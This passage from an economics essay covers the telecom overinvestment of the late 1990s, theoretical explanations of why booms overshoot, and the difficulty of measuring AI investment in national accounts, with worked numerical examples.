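McCarthy also looked at each industry's *investment rate*, its yearly investment in equipment divided by its stock of equipment. The telephone industry's rate had stayed between 15 and 20 per cent since the 1980s, but in 2000 it reached almost 33 per cent, the highest since 1948. Before the surge, the industry's profits had grown by about 3.5 per cent a year after inflation. McCarthy estimated that they would have to grow by 8.7 to 10.1 per cent a year to justify the new rate, which seems very unlikely for such a mature industry.

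Other industries may have had a milder version of the same problem. Across 54 industries, those that had invested most heavily in the late 1990s generally cut their investment rates most in 2001. An industry whose average rate had been 10 points higher cut it by about 2.7 points more. Some of this is arithmetic, because an equal percentage cut takes more points off a high rate than a low one. But equal cuts would produce this pattern on their own only if every industry had cut by about a quarter, and total equipment spending fell by only 9 per cent.

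McCarthy suggests that heavy investors had either built up too much capital or become more pessimistic about future sales, but could not separate the two explanations. In an earlier paper, McCarthy had found a large capital overhang in communications but only a modest one in the economy as a whole. The telephone industry was therefore an extreme case, though probably not the only one.

High share prices may have contributed less to the investment boom than people often suppose. McCarthy's *Equipment Expenditures since 1995* (2001) estimates that equipment spending in the late 1990s would have been quite similar if share values had stayed near their recent average. That estimate covers business as a whole, so it does not show that companies such as Level 3 could have built their networks without high share prices.

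### A mild recession and faster productivity growth

The wider economy came through the bust surprisingly well. Information technology investment had added about three-quarters of a percentage point a year to American economic growth from 1998 to 2000, and subtracted 0.4 points in 2001. Yet GDP was very slightly higher at the end of 2001 than a year before, and grew by 2.9 per cent in 2002. Consumers kept spending, as Li (2007) notes in *Learning By Investing*, which builds a model of overshooting inspired by this episode.

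The correction in information technology as a whole was also short. Spending fell by 17 per cent in 2001, was flat in 2002 and rose by 15.5 per cent in 2003, according to Doms. Spending on communications equipment took longer to recover and fell again in 2002, by almost 10 per cent. McCarthy found in earlier work that companies had largely worked off the overhang in communications equipment by 2003.

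Growth in output per hour rose from 1.4 per cent a year between 1973 and 1995 to 3.1 per cent a year from then until the end of 2003, including over 4 per cent a year after 2000. Doms argues that if businesses had bought a great deal of useless equipment, total factor productivity would have suffered, but it rose too, and industries that used information technology heavily contributed more than their share.

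This is good evidence that most businesses did not waste their money on computers, but it is a weak test of telecom investment, because even a very expensive mistake there would hardly show up in national figures. If carriers wasted $200 billion that could have earned 10 per cent a year elsewhere, the loss would be $20 billion a year, or about 0.2 per cent of GDP.

### Who used the networks afterwards

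Much of the benefit went to companies that bought the networks cheaply. Caslon, an Australian consultancy, cites an OECD estimate that between 2000 and 2004 American companies sold international networks worth more than $30 billion to foreign buyers for $4 billion. A buyer who pays $4 million for a cable that cost $30 million needs $400,000 a year after expenses to earn a 10 per cent return, while the original owner needed $3 million. The buyer can therefore charge far less. Competing with such buyers was hard for carriers that had avoided bankruptcy and still had to pay interest on the full cost of their networks.

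The surplus took years to absorb. In July 2001 Coffman and Odlyzko thought supply and demand might roughly balance within a few years if traffic kept doubling every year. But by September 2002 Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers and a WorldCom executive, expected growth of perhaps only 40 per cent the next year. A network with ten times the capacity it needs fills up in a little over three years if traffic doubles annually, and in almost seven if traffic grows by 40 per cent a year.

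Large new uses for the networks did arrive later. Google began buying dark fibre in the mid-2000s to connect its data centres, YouTube opened in 2005, and Netflix started streaming films in 2007. These companies needed cheap long-distance capacity, which the overbuilding had helped to provide.

Better fibre came on the market, and much of the fibre that carriers had buried in 2000 probably never carried any traffic. But carriers often buried four ducts and put fibre in only one, so later owners could thread the new fibre through the empty ducts without digging again.

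## Economic explanations of why booms overshoot

British railway companies in the 1840s and American telecom carriers in the 1990s both built more than their customers would pay for. Economists have at least five explanations for this. In some, investors make predictable mistakes, while in others they act sensibly on the information they have and still end up with too much capital. The difference matters because slowing a boom would help under some explanations and do harm under others.

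### Learning the size of a market by building for it

In 1996, nobody knew how much network capacity Americans would eventually pay for, and one way to find out was to keep building until demand was met. The economist Joseph Zeira analysed this kind of problem in *Investment as a Process of Search* (1987), where a firm can learn how profitable it could be only by investing more. His *Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes* (1997) applied the idea to share prices.

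Suppose a share has just paid a dividend of $5, dividends are growing by 5 per cent a year, and investors could earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere. If growth stopped for good today, the share would be worth $50. If growth has a one-in-ten chance of stopping each year, the share is worth about $66, because investors will pay for the chance of further growth. When growth does stop, the price falls by 24 per cent, even though the dividend has not fallen and investors had priced the share correctly.

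Investors may also become more confident the longer growth lasts. If they come to think the chance of it stopping is only one in fifty, the same share is worth about $88 and eventually falls by 43 per cent.

Zeira then models a whole economy. Firms add capital as fast as they can. Each new machine is as productive as the last until total capital reaches a limit, after which extra machines produce nothing. Firms discover the limit only when they reach it, and share prices crash at that moment.

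Zeira compares the model with the American crashes of 1929 and 1987. Just after each crash, share prices were still higher than at the start of the boom, as one would expect if profits really had risen. The British railway mania fits less well, since shares in established railways ended 1850 about 27 per cent below their level at the start of 1843. Zeira's model leaves out the possibility that new lines can take traffic from old ones.

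Barbarino and Jovanovic (2004), in *Shakeouts and Market Crashes*, fitted a similar model to the American telecom industry from 1971 to 2001. In this model, customers buy up to a certain amount of capacity at a fixed price, and the price collapses if companies build more than that.

Whether companies get bolder as they build depends on their initial beliefs about the market. Barbarino and Jovanovic assume companies believe that a market that has absorbed any given amount of capacity has about a 67 per cent chance of absorbing twice that amount. Companies that have built 100 units therefore see a one-in-three chance that the market will not absorb another 100, but once they have built 1,000, they see only about a 5 per cent chance of this. In the 2007 version of their paper, Barbarino and Jovanovic argue that such beliefs are appropriate if most new markets are duds and only a few grow large.

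Companies invest more each year until the crash, but still more slowly than would be best for the industry. A company that tests the limit of the market bears the cost alone, while its rivals also learn from the result, so it tests too little. By this reasoning, telecom capacity should have grown faster and the crash should have come sooner.

Barbarino and Jovanovic chose their model's numbers to match telecom's average price-earnings ratio and growth, so a reasonable overall fit is not strong evidence for the model. The fit is also poor in the late 1990s, the years that most need explaining, when shares and sales grew faster than the model predicts. The model also assumes that every company has the same accurate information, but newcomers and veterans held very different beliefs about how fast internet traffic was growing.

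### Li's model of a technology of unknown size

Geng Li, an economist at the Federal Reserve, extended this approach to the whole economy in 2007 and restated the model in July 2026. In the model, a new technology can multiply the output from a given amount of capital by a factor *A*, but only once firms have installed enough new equipment. The new equipment also makes older assets more productive, as stock-control software might help a shop make better use of its existing lorries.

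If *K*<sub>0</sub> is the capital that firms had before the technology arrived, *K* is the capital they have now and *α* is capital's share of income, output is

*Y* = *K*<sub>0</sub><sup>*α*−1</sup> × *K*, while *K* is below *K*\*

*Y* = *A* × *K*<sup>*α*</sup>, once *K* reaches *K*\*

The threshold *K*\* is the capital needed to get the full benefit of the technology:

*K*\* = *K*<sub>0</sub> × *A*<sup>1/(1−*α*)</sup>

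Output rises in proportion to capital up to the threshold, beyond which the technology's potential is exhausted and extra capital brings diminishing returns.

Suppose *α* is one-third, *A* is 1.2 and firms start with $100 billion of capital. The threshold is then about $131 billion. If the interest rate is 6 per cent and, as Li assumes, capital does not wear out, the model gives these figures:

| Capital ($ billion) | Output ($ billion a year) | Yearly output from another $1 of capital |
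|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.0 | 18 cents |
| 120 | 21.6 | 18 cents |
| 131 (the threshold) | 23.7 | 6 cents |
| 150 | 24.7 | 5.5 cents |

Until they reach the threshold, firms get 18 cents a year from each extra dollar they invest, three times what it costs them in interest. They cannot tell how close the threshold is, because the return does not decline as they approach it. Firms that build up to $150 billion expect output of $27 billion if they are still below the threshold. They get $24.7 billion, work out from this that *A* is 1.2, and realise that they should have stopped at $131 billion. Another dollar now adds less to output than it costs in interest, and about 8 per cent less than it would have added just past the threshold.

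This overshoot does little damage in Li's model. The surplus $19 billion still earns about 5.7 per cent on average instead of 6 per cent, a loss of roughly $50 million a year. Most of the harm therefore comes from the sudden drop in spending when firms discover the threshold. The model probably understates how much capital real booms waste, because some real investments, such as unused fibre trenches, earn nothing.

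Li also asks when investment will accelerate on the way to the threshold. The answer depends on the *hazard rate* of investors' beliefs, which is roughly the chance that the technology is only just as large as *A*, given that it is at least that large. If *φ* is the probability density of *A* and *Φ* is the probability that the technology is no larger than *A*, the hazard rate is

*H*(*A*) = *φ*(*A*) ÷ [1 − *Φ*(*A*)]

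Investment accelerates if, for every *A* and every *γ* greater than 1,

*H*(*γA*) ÷ *H*(*A*) < 1 ÷ *γ*

Doubling *A*, for example, has to cut the hazard rate by more than half. Each success then makes the next, larger investment look safer. The table compares two beliefs that start with the same hazard rate.

| Size of the technology (*A*) | Hazard rate, exponential belief | Hazard rate, truncated Cauchy belief |
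|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

An exponential belief has a constant hazard rate, so it fails the condition everywhere. The *truncated Cauchy* belief, *φ*(*A*) = 2 ÷ {*π*[1 + (*A* − 1)²]} for *A* above 1, gives enormous breakthroughs much more weight. Its hazard rate more than halves as *A* rises from 3 to 6, and again from 6 to 12.

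Li offers the truncated Cauchy distribution as an example that satisfies the condition, but it does so only when *A* is above about 2.5. A technology that multiplied an economy's output by 2.5 without any extra capital would be extraordinary. Most technologies would surely have an *A* between 1 and 2, where the hazard rate does not decline overall.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for investment to grow. In Li's simulation, investors hold an exponential belief and the boom lasts nine years before it overshoots. A different weakness of the simulation is that it models a closed economy, where people must consume less for firms to invest more. That raises interest rates and lowers share prices during the boom, whereas share prices rose in the 1990s.

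A more general difficulty is that nobody can observe what investors believed about *A* before a boom began. An economist with enough freedom to choose those beliefs could make almost any boom look rational. Li accepts that the argument works only if investors' beliefs match the true range of possible technologies.

### Perez's sequence of installation, crash and deployment

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economic historian Carlota Perez starts from finance rather than firms' beliefs. She argues that each technological revolution takes about half a century and has two main periods. In the first, *installation*, financiers looking for high returns back the new technology against the established industries. They pay for its infrastructure, but their success draws in speculators, and share prices stop reflecting profits. After a crash, governments reform finance,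 and producers take over from financiers in deciding what to build. In the second, *deployment*, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy and many more people benefit.

This describes the internet quite well. Speculators paid for fibre in the 1990s, lost their money, and left behind cheap networks that later companies used to stream films. British railways also carried far more traffic in the decades after the mania than during it, but there was another railway mania in the 1860s, when by this account speculation should have been over.

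Electricity fits the theory less easily. American factories made their largest productivity gains in the 1920s, before the crash of 1929. Perez places electricity in an earlier revolution, along with steel and heavy engineering, and treats the 1920s as the speculative phase of cars and mass production. That reading is defensible, but it shows how much the theory depends on where one draws the boundaries between revolutions. With only five revolutions since the 1770s, and some freedom to choose what belongs to each, it would be hard to find a case that clearly contradicted the theory.

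The same choice determines what the theory implies about AI. Perez dates the computer revolution from 1971 and its crash from 2000. If AI belongs to that revolution, it should be part of a relatively calm deployment, but if it starts a new one, a speculative boom and a crash should follow. The theory gives no clear way to tell in advance which is the case.

### How rational share prices can look like a bubble

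In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pastor and Veronesi (2009) try to explain share prices, not how much firms build. In their model, the kind of risk investors face changes as a new technology spreads. While few firms use the technology, its failure would hurt only those firms. Investors can protect themselves by owning many other shares, so they demand little extra return. Once the whole economy looks likely to adopt the technology, a disappointment would hurt most of their investments at once. Investors then demand a higher return, which lowers what they will pay for the shares.

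Suppose investors expect a company to earn $4 a share every year and require a 5 per cent return, so the share is worth $80. Good news about the technology raises expected earnings to $6, and the price rises to $120. More good news then raises expected earnings to $6.60, but it also convinces investors that the technology will spread everywhere, and they now require 8 per cent. The price falls by almost a third, to $82.50, even though the technology has done better than anyone expected.

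Investors could not have made easy money by predicting this rise and fall, because nobody knows at the beginning which technologies will spread. Most will not, and their shares will fade without rising very far. Historians who study only successful technologies will keep finding the same pattern, and may conclude that investors should have seen it coming. Pastor and Veronesi describe the apparent bubbles as "observable ex post but unpredictable ex ante". The bubbles should be largest for technologies that are very uncertain and spread quickly.

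Pastor and Veronesi found support for these predictions in the share prices of American railroads from 1830 to 1861 and internet companies from 1992 to 2005. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) ranks their account among the most successful attempts to improve on "investors went crazy" as an explanation. However, Campbell and Turner found little support for Pastor and Veronesi's account in the British railway mania.

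Changing risk also does not easily explain the size of the largest crashes. The Nasdaq fell by 78 per cent between 2000 and 2002. If investors had expected constant earnings throughout, the required return would have had to rise from 5 per cent to about 23 per cent to produce that fall. Share prices are more sensitive to the required return when earnings are expected to grow. But even if investors had expected perpetual growth of 4 per cent a year throughout, the required return would have had to rise from 6 per cent to about 13 per cent. Changing risk may have contributed to the crash, but investors must also have become much less hopeful about profits. A change in risk also does not explain why carriers had dug so many trenches.

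### Forgetting that competitors are building too

Companies may overbuild because they notice high profits but forget that their competitors have noticed them too. The best evidence for this comes from cargo ships, which are an old technology but unusually easy to study. Ships of a similar type do similar work, owners trade them second-hand, and new ones take long enough to build that owners have to guess what the market will be like on delivery.

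In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson found that when ships are earning a lot, owners order more new ships and pay more for used ones. Earnings fall again once the new ships arrive, and people who bought when earnings were high tended to get poor returns. Greenwood and Hanson attribute this pattern to owners overestimating how long a rise in demand will last and underestimating how many ships their competitors will order.

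Small errors of this kind can together do a lot of damage. Suppose an industry has 100 ships, and each has to earn $10 million a year to cover its cost. A rise in trade lifts earnings to $20 million a ship. Each extra ship lowers every ship's earnings by $0.2 million, so owners should order 50 more. But if they overlook one in six of the ships others are ordering, they will order 60 and think the total is 50. The second error is to assume that the rise in trade is permanent when half of it is temporary.

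| What the owners get wrong | New ships | Earnings per ship afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | $10 million |
| They overlook one in six new ships | 60 | $8 million |
| They treat temporary demand as permanent | 50 | $5 million |
| Both | 60 | $3 million |

Technology companies have made similar mistakes. Global Crossing underestimated its competitors, and hardly anyone in the 1840s added up the revenue that all the planned British railways would need.

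The shipping results may not carry over to new technologies. Ship owners have decades of earnings to learn from and still overreact to the last few years, but investors in a new technology may have no profits to extrapolate from, as with most of the local telephone carriers that started after 1996. They have to rely on forecasts or on stories about similar technologies. Low returns can also follow a boom without any error by investors, who may accept lower returns in good times because they feel richer or less worried about risk.

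### Races for a few dominant positions

When only a few firms can win, a firm can spend too much even if it knows exactly what its competitors are building. Economists model this as a *contest*, in which firms spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize.

The simplest version works like a lottery. A prize is worth *V*, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. A firm that spends *x* while its rivals spend *S* between them can expect to make

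*V* × *x* ÷ (*x* + *S*) − *x*

It should keep spending until another dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly one dollar, which happens when

*V* × *S* ÷ (*x* + *S*)² = 1

If there are *n* identical firms, *S* is (*n* − 1)*x*. Each firm then spends *V*(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*², and together they spend *V*(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*.

If two firms compete for a prize of $1,000 billion, they spend $500 billion in total. Five firms spend $800 billion and ten spend $900 billion, so more competition leaves less of the prize as profit.

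With five firms, each spends $160 billion for a one-in-five chance of winning, which gives it an expected profit of $40 billion. If one of them spends only $80 billion, its chance of winning drops to 11 per cent and its expected profit to about $31 billion. If it spends $240 billion, its expected profit is about $33 billion. No firm can do better by changing its own spending, even though all five would be better off if they all spent less.

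This lottery exaggerates the waste, because the prize stays the same size however much the firms spend. Real data centres also produce something useful. In *The AI investment race*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) therefore compares what AI companies invest with the amount that would be best for society. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, published the working paper in July.

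In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, AI companies compete for a few dominant positions and can gain a head start by committing money early. They borrow some of that money and raise some through *circular financing*. For example, a cloud company might buy $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, and the developer might promise to spend $10 billion on the cloud company's computers. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and its customer. Lucent took the same risk in the 1990s when it lent customers money to buy its equipment.

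Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's numbers using company accounts and publicly disclosed deals. In the baseline, which *The AI investment race* describes as conservative, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. Where demand is less elastic, they invest about three times as much as is efficient. Elasticity probably matters because cheaper computing leads to fewer new uses when demand is inelastic, so more of what a company gains from an extra data centre comes from taking its rivals' customers.

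The model also helps explain why a bust might be severe. AI hardware is specialised, so a company in trouble would have to sell it to other AI companies, which would probably be short of money at the same time. Losses from these forced sales grow with debt. One company's failure can also spread to others through their financial links, especially if a few large companies are at the centre of the network. Larger booms therefore end in deeper busts, and only a very productive technology can sustain the boom.

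The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the same model to compare two outcomes. In one, AI earns all the revenue that companies hope for. In the other, its productivity is 50 per cent lower and some of the financing unwinds. As companies commit more money, the industry's surplus (revenue minus capital spending and debt payments) shrinks, and it could become negative in the second outcome. This surplus excludes what AI is worth to users beyond what they pay, so a negative surplus would not show that society had lost out.

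The figure of 1.5 depends on a disputed estimate of what society gains from AI and on the assumption that a few companies will end up with most of the market, so it is not a count of surplus data centres. Carriers in the 1990s raced to connect the same cities, and most of them found that there was no dominant position to win, only a very cheap commodity to sell. If computing power also becomes a cheap commodity, companies may still overinvest, but because they misjudged the prize rather than because they competed rationally for it.

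### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation makes at least one prediction that the others do not.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Learning by investing | Across many technologies, including those that never crash, investors earn a normal return on average |
| Installation and deployment | The technology's benefits spread most widely after the crash, once control has passed from financiers to producers |
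| Changing risk | Shares fall while expected profits hold up, and they begin to move more closely with the whole market |
| Neglect of competitors | High profits today predict poor returns on what companies build next |
| Races | Companies keep spending even when they expect the industry as a whole to do badly |

The last two explanations are easy to confuse because the industry builds too much in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to show a company an accurate total of what everyone is building. A company that had overlooked its competitors should cut its plans, while a company in a race may not, and may even spend more if it sees from the total that its rivals are only slightly ahead.

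People at AT&T were disappointed when Odlyzko corrected its managers' view of traffic growth. This suggests that the managers' earlier expectations had been sincere, since people spending only to keep up with rivals would have had less reason to care. But carriers were also racing one another for customers.

The prediction about learning is the hardest to test. Testing it requires a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed, along with the amount invested in each. A list of famous booms leaves out failures and successes that drew little attention, so average returns calculated from it could be too high or too low.

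Different explanations may apply to the same boom at different times. The learning models fit the British railway mania best in mid-1845, when investors could reasonably have been unsure how large the network should be. Neglect of competitors fits better from mid-1846, when investors could have added up the lines Parliament had approved.

### Whether curbing a boom would help

If investors are learning from a boom, curbing it mostly delays what they learn. Barbarino and Jovanovic find that carriers built too slowly, which would even justify a subsidy. Li is more cautious, answering "Not necessarily" to the question of whether governments should curb investment in advance to avoid an overshoot. The firms in Li's model have already allowed for the risk of building too much, and a government would not know *A* any better than they do.

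Pastor and Veronesi's explanation gives no reason to intervene either, because under it share prices are already correct. If Perez is right, a government that stopped the speculation early would also keep some of the infrastructure that people use later from being built. Reforming finance after the crash would do more good.

If companies are failing to account for their competitors, curbing the boom would help, and the companies themselves would benefit. This may not require a tax or a ban, because a regulator could collect every company's construction plans and publish the total, which would have been useful to railway investors in 1845.

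Information would not be enough to stop a race. In the five-firm lottery, if every firm cut its spending from $160 billion to $80 billion, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, and its expected profit would triple to $120 billion. But any one firm could then raise its expected profit to about $189 billion by secretly spending $246 billion. An agreement to slow down therefore needs someone to enforce it. A limit imposed by one country could also let companies in another win the prize.

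A race can also offset underinvestment, since companies may invest too little in a new technology when its social return exceeds its private return. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that high American share prices may be making up for a natural shortage of private investment in AI. If investment would otherwise be too low, curbing competition could make matters worse. Rungcharoenkitkul's comparison with the best level for society is meant to settle whether a race pushes investment too high, but the answer depends on an accurate estimate of AI's benefits beyond the companies investing in it.

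The case for limiting debt is stronger than the case for limiting construction. A regulator who wants to stop companies building too many data centres has to know how many is too many. Rules on borrowing, or on how much of a loan a single AI company can account for, require less foresight. They could make a bust less damaging even if the amount of investment turned out to be about right. The BIS similarly suggests that financial regulators may need to do more to restrain risk-taking during booms. The main drawback is that companies without large profits would find it harder to compete, which could leave the market to the few that can pay for data centres out of their own earnings.

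## Which spending belongs to which technology

No statistical office records "investment in electricity" or "investment in AI". Statisticians classify an asset by its type, such as a building or a computer, and by the industry that buys it, but not by the purpose of the purchase. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, confirm that the American national accounts have no line for AI. Anyone who wants a figure has to decide how much of the recorded spending happened because of AI, a problem called *attribution*. Reasonable methods can give answers for the same year that differ by a factor of four.

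### Factories, servers and the year 2000

Railway spending is the easiest to count, because railway companies did little except build and run railways, so their accounts cover nearly all of it. Spending on electricity became harder to count once its use spread beyond the utilities. Suppose a manufacturer in 1925 spent $500,000 on a new factory: $350,000 on the building, $100,000 on machines and $50,000 on motors and wiring. A count of electrical equipment would include only the $50,000. But if the owner built the factory to give each machine its own motor, electricity was the reason for the whole $500,000, most of which the statistics would record as spending on a building.

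Spending in the late 1990s is also hard to classify because of the Y2K problem. Many old programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900, so companies hurried to repair or replace them. Suppose a company spent $2 million in 1999 on servers that replaced a system with this fault and also ran its first website. The purchase could count as Y2K spending, internet spending or ordinary replacement.

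If the company would have replaced the old system in 2001 anyway, the date problem moved $2 million of investment from 2001 to 1999. Total investment over the three years barely changed, but both the boom and the bust looked larger. Doms's low estimate for Y2K repairs depends on how one treats purchases like this.

### Why real shares mislead

Statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. If this year's $1,000 computer does twice as much as last year's, they treat the price as having roughly halved, so *real* spending doubles even if businesses spend the same number of dollars. Real spending is therefore a good measure of how much computing businesses have bought, but not of how much of the economy's money they have spent on it.

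Suppose a country spends $100 billion a year on computers and $9,900 billion on everything else. Over ten years, computer prices fall by 20 per cent a year and other prices stay the same. Computers stay at 1 per cent of spending throughout, but their share rises from 1 to 8.6 per cent at the first year's prices, and from 0.1 to 1 per cent at the last year's prices. Computers' 27 per cent share of American equipment investment in 1996 was a real (price-adjusted) share like these.

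The distortion is far larger for AI. In *Measuring the AI economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that American spending on AI computing grew by over 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output adjusted for quality grew by over 2,000 per cent a year. At those rates, spending rose about sixfold over the two years and quality-adjusted output rose more than 400-fold. An activity that grew that much from 0.1 per cent of the economy would end up as about 30 per cent of it, measured at the starting year's prices. Korinek and McKelvey propose separate "AI GDP" statistics to track this growth, which would help measure how much AI Americans are getting but would not help compare the AI boom with the railways.

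Shares in current prices avoid this problem, but they rise when equipment gets more expensive. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs. Guckes and Bell (2026) find in *September 2026 Data Center Report* that the cost of new data centres is rising faster than their size. Some of the recent growth in AI's share of GDP therefore comes from higher prices rather than more computing.

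### Four ways to count AI investment

*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by three Federal Reserve economists (Soto, Thieu and Allen, July 2026), is the best short guide to the available figures. They recommend following company accounts, construction and equipment purchases together, because each misses something important. Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, add a method that starts from individual building projects.

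The table compares the main methods. The company total comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026). The share of GDP comes from an October 2025 article by the columnist Justin Fox, republished by Advisor Perspectives.

| Method | What it counts | What it leaves out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of large technology companies | Everything they build or buy worldwide, including warehouses | Data centres they lease; most other companies | $245 billion in 2024 |
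| Information processing equipment and software in the national accounts | All purchases by American businesses, including office laptops | Data-centre buildings | 4.4% of GDP, or about $1.3 trillion a year, in mid-2025 |
| Spending above a pre-boom trend | Unusual growth in computer purchases, plus data-centre buildings | Software | About $60 billion a year at the end of 2024 |
| Project-level construction data | American data centres and the equipment inside them | Projects that developers have not yet announced | About $60 billion a year at the end of 2024 |

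#### Company accounts

Journalists most often quote the capital spending of the *hyperscalers*, the few companies that run the largest data centres. Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) reports that the five largest (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle) are on course to spend more than $750 billion in 2026. These figures are timely and come from published accounts, but the companies do not separate AI from the rest of their business.

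Amazon is the clearest example, because it also builds warehouses. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. But that share covers everything Amazon has accumulated, and its recent purchases are different. Carpinelli and colleagues quote its chief executive as expecting the "vast majority" of more than $100 billion of capital spending in 2025 to go towards AI. Applying the one-third share to new spending would probably greatly understate the amount going to AI.

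The companies also build abroad. Fortune (2026) quotes an estimate by the investment firm Apollo that hyperscalers would spend $646 billion in 2026, "or about 2% of US GDP". This compares worldwide spending with US output. If 50 to 70 per cent of the money is spent in the United States, the share falls to 1–1.4 per cent. Company totals also include land, which GDP does not count as investment because land is not produced.

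Leasing causes the opposite error. When a hyperscaler rents a data centre from a developer, the developer pays for the building. Soto and colleagues warn that as hyperscalers lease more of their capacity, their accounts could increasingly understate AI investment.

#### Categories in the national accounts

National accounts cover every business, but their categories are much too broad to isolate AI spending. "Computers and peripheral equipment" includes office printers as well as AI servers, and "communications equipment" includes mobile phones and broadcasting gear. Software is especially hard to separate because businesses were already spending heavily on it before the boom. Carpinelli and colleagues put software investment at roughly three times hardware investment in 2025. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* finds that information equipment,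 software and data-centre construction made up a third of all business investment in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since 1947. That share reflects the importance of computing in general, since much of it is spending on things like payroll systems and laptops.

Some analysts include research and development in AI investment, since training an AI model can count as research. But that category includes unrelated work, such as the search for new drugs, and adding it can count the same computing twice. If Amazon buys a server and an AI developer rents it to train a model, the purchase counts as investment in equipment and the rent can count as investment in research. GDP properly includes both, because it does not subtract wear on the server. A measure of the computing capacity companies have built should include only the purchase.

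#### Spending above a trend

Brandsaas and colleagues try to exclude ordinary laptops from their estimate of data-centre spending. They fit a trend to business spending on computers from 2015 to 2022, extend it, and count any spending above it as data-centre equipment. They then add spending on data-centre buildings, which the Census Bureau records separately.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, used a similar method in June 2026. It extended the trend in computer spending as a share of GDP and added its own estimate of spending on networking equipment. For that estimate, it scaled up the sales of Arista, which has 19 per cent of the world market for data-centre Ethernet switches, to a total market of about $36 billion a year. It assigned 70 per cent of that, about $25 billion, to the United States and added a separate estimate for Nvidia's networking equipment.

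How much of the spending counts as AI depends on which years set the trend. Suppose businesses spent $80 billion on computers in 2015, $90 billion in 2019, $125 billion in 2022 and $250 billion in 2025. Each trend in the table is a straight line through the first and last years of its base period, extended to 2025.

| Base period | Expected spending in 2025 | Spending attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
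| 2015 to 2019 | $105 billion | $145 billion |
| 2015 to 2022 | $144 billion | $106 billion |
| 2019 to 2022 | $160 billion | $90 billion |

The right choice depends on whether the purchases of 2020 to 2022 were a temporary rush to equip people working from home or a lasting change. Brandsaas and colleagues report that their trend is similar if the base period ends in 2021 or 2023 instead of 2022, but the start of the period still matters.

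Measuring the trend as a share of GDP rather than in dollars also changes the estimate of AI spending. If $125 billion was 0.5 per cent of GDP in 2022 and GDP then grew by a fifth, a constant share would imply $150 billion in 2025. A trend that was flat in dollars would stay at $125 billion, so the estimate of AI spending would be $25 billion higher. Epoch AI's GDP-share trend seems preferable after high inflation, because with a flat dollar trend, growth caused by inflation would be counted as AI spending.

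Both versions get less reliable with time. In the example, the highest and lowest trends are $55 billion apart in 2025 and would be about $100 billion apart by 2030. Soto and colleagues also say that other changes in the economy gradually make the old trend a worse guide to what would have happened without AI. For now, there is good evidence that the method is capturing AI spending. Epoch AI finds that computer spending since mid-2023 has closely followed both American imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers.

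#### Individual projects

Brandsaas and colleagues also build an estimate from a database of construction projects. They find that developers abandon about a third of planned data centres. The rest start construction after about 11 months on average, and a $1 billion project then takes about 19 months to build. A planned $900 million data centre therefore adds about $600 million to expected spending, beginning about a year later and spread over construction.

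The results closely match those of the trend method up to 2025, which supports both methods. But a few enormous projects strongly affect the total. When Brandsaas and colleagues simulated spending in the second quarter of 2026 from plans announced by September 2025, the middle 90 per cent of results ranged from $240 billion to $450 billion a year, mostly because different projects dropped out in each run.

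Other construction figures are easy to misread. Guckes and Bell count $84.1 billion of data-centre *starts* in the first seven months of 2026, but a project's value is counted as a start when work begins, even if most of the spending comes later. Industrial Info Resources reports that American businesses invested $44.7 billion in data centres in the first quarter of 2026. This is almost certainly an annual rate, meaning four times the quarter's spending. The BEA normally publishes quarterly investment that way, and Brandsaas and colleagues put spending on data-centre buildings at about $40 billion a year in early 2025. If so, businesses spent about $11 billion in the quarter, on the buildings alone.

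#### Why the estimates for 2024 are so far apart

The large technology companies spent four times as much in 2024 as the trend and project methods attribute to American data centres at the end of that year. Foreign data centres, warehouses and ordinary computing explain much of the difference, but the official statistics may also be missing some AI equipment. Carpinelli and colleagues suggest that statisticians may sometimes classify AI servers as supplies that a business uses up, which do not count as investment. If so, estimates based on the national accounts would be too low even with a well-chosen trend.

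### What imports do to the contribution to growth

AI spending adds less to GDP when the equipment comes from abroad, because GDP subtracts imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If an American company buys a $10 million server from Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $10 million and GDP does not change. Most of a data centre's value is in its equipment, most of which is imported.

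*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, compares AI-related investment with investment in the dot-com years across four categories: information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data-centre construction. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What did Q1 2026 GDP actually show*, these categories added 0.97 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, more than the equivalent figure for 2000. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports that AI's share of growth was also higher.

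Adding up investment categories counts imported equipment at its full price. Carpinelli and colleagues subtract imports of technology goods from investment in information equipment and software. This cuts the contribution for the first quarter of 2025 from above 1 point to almost 0.3. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. The three-quarter average is a little under 0.4 points, well below half the St. Louis figure, although the categories are not identical.

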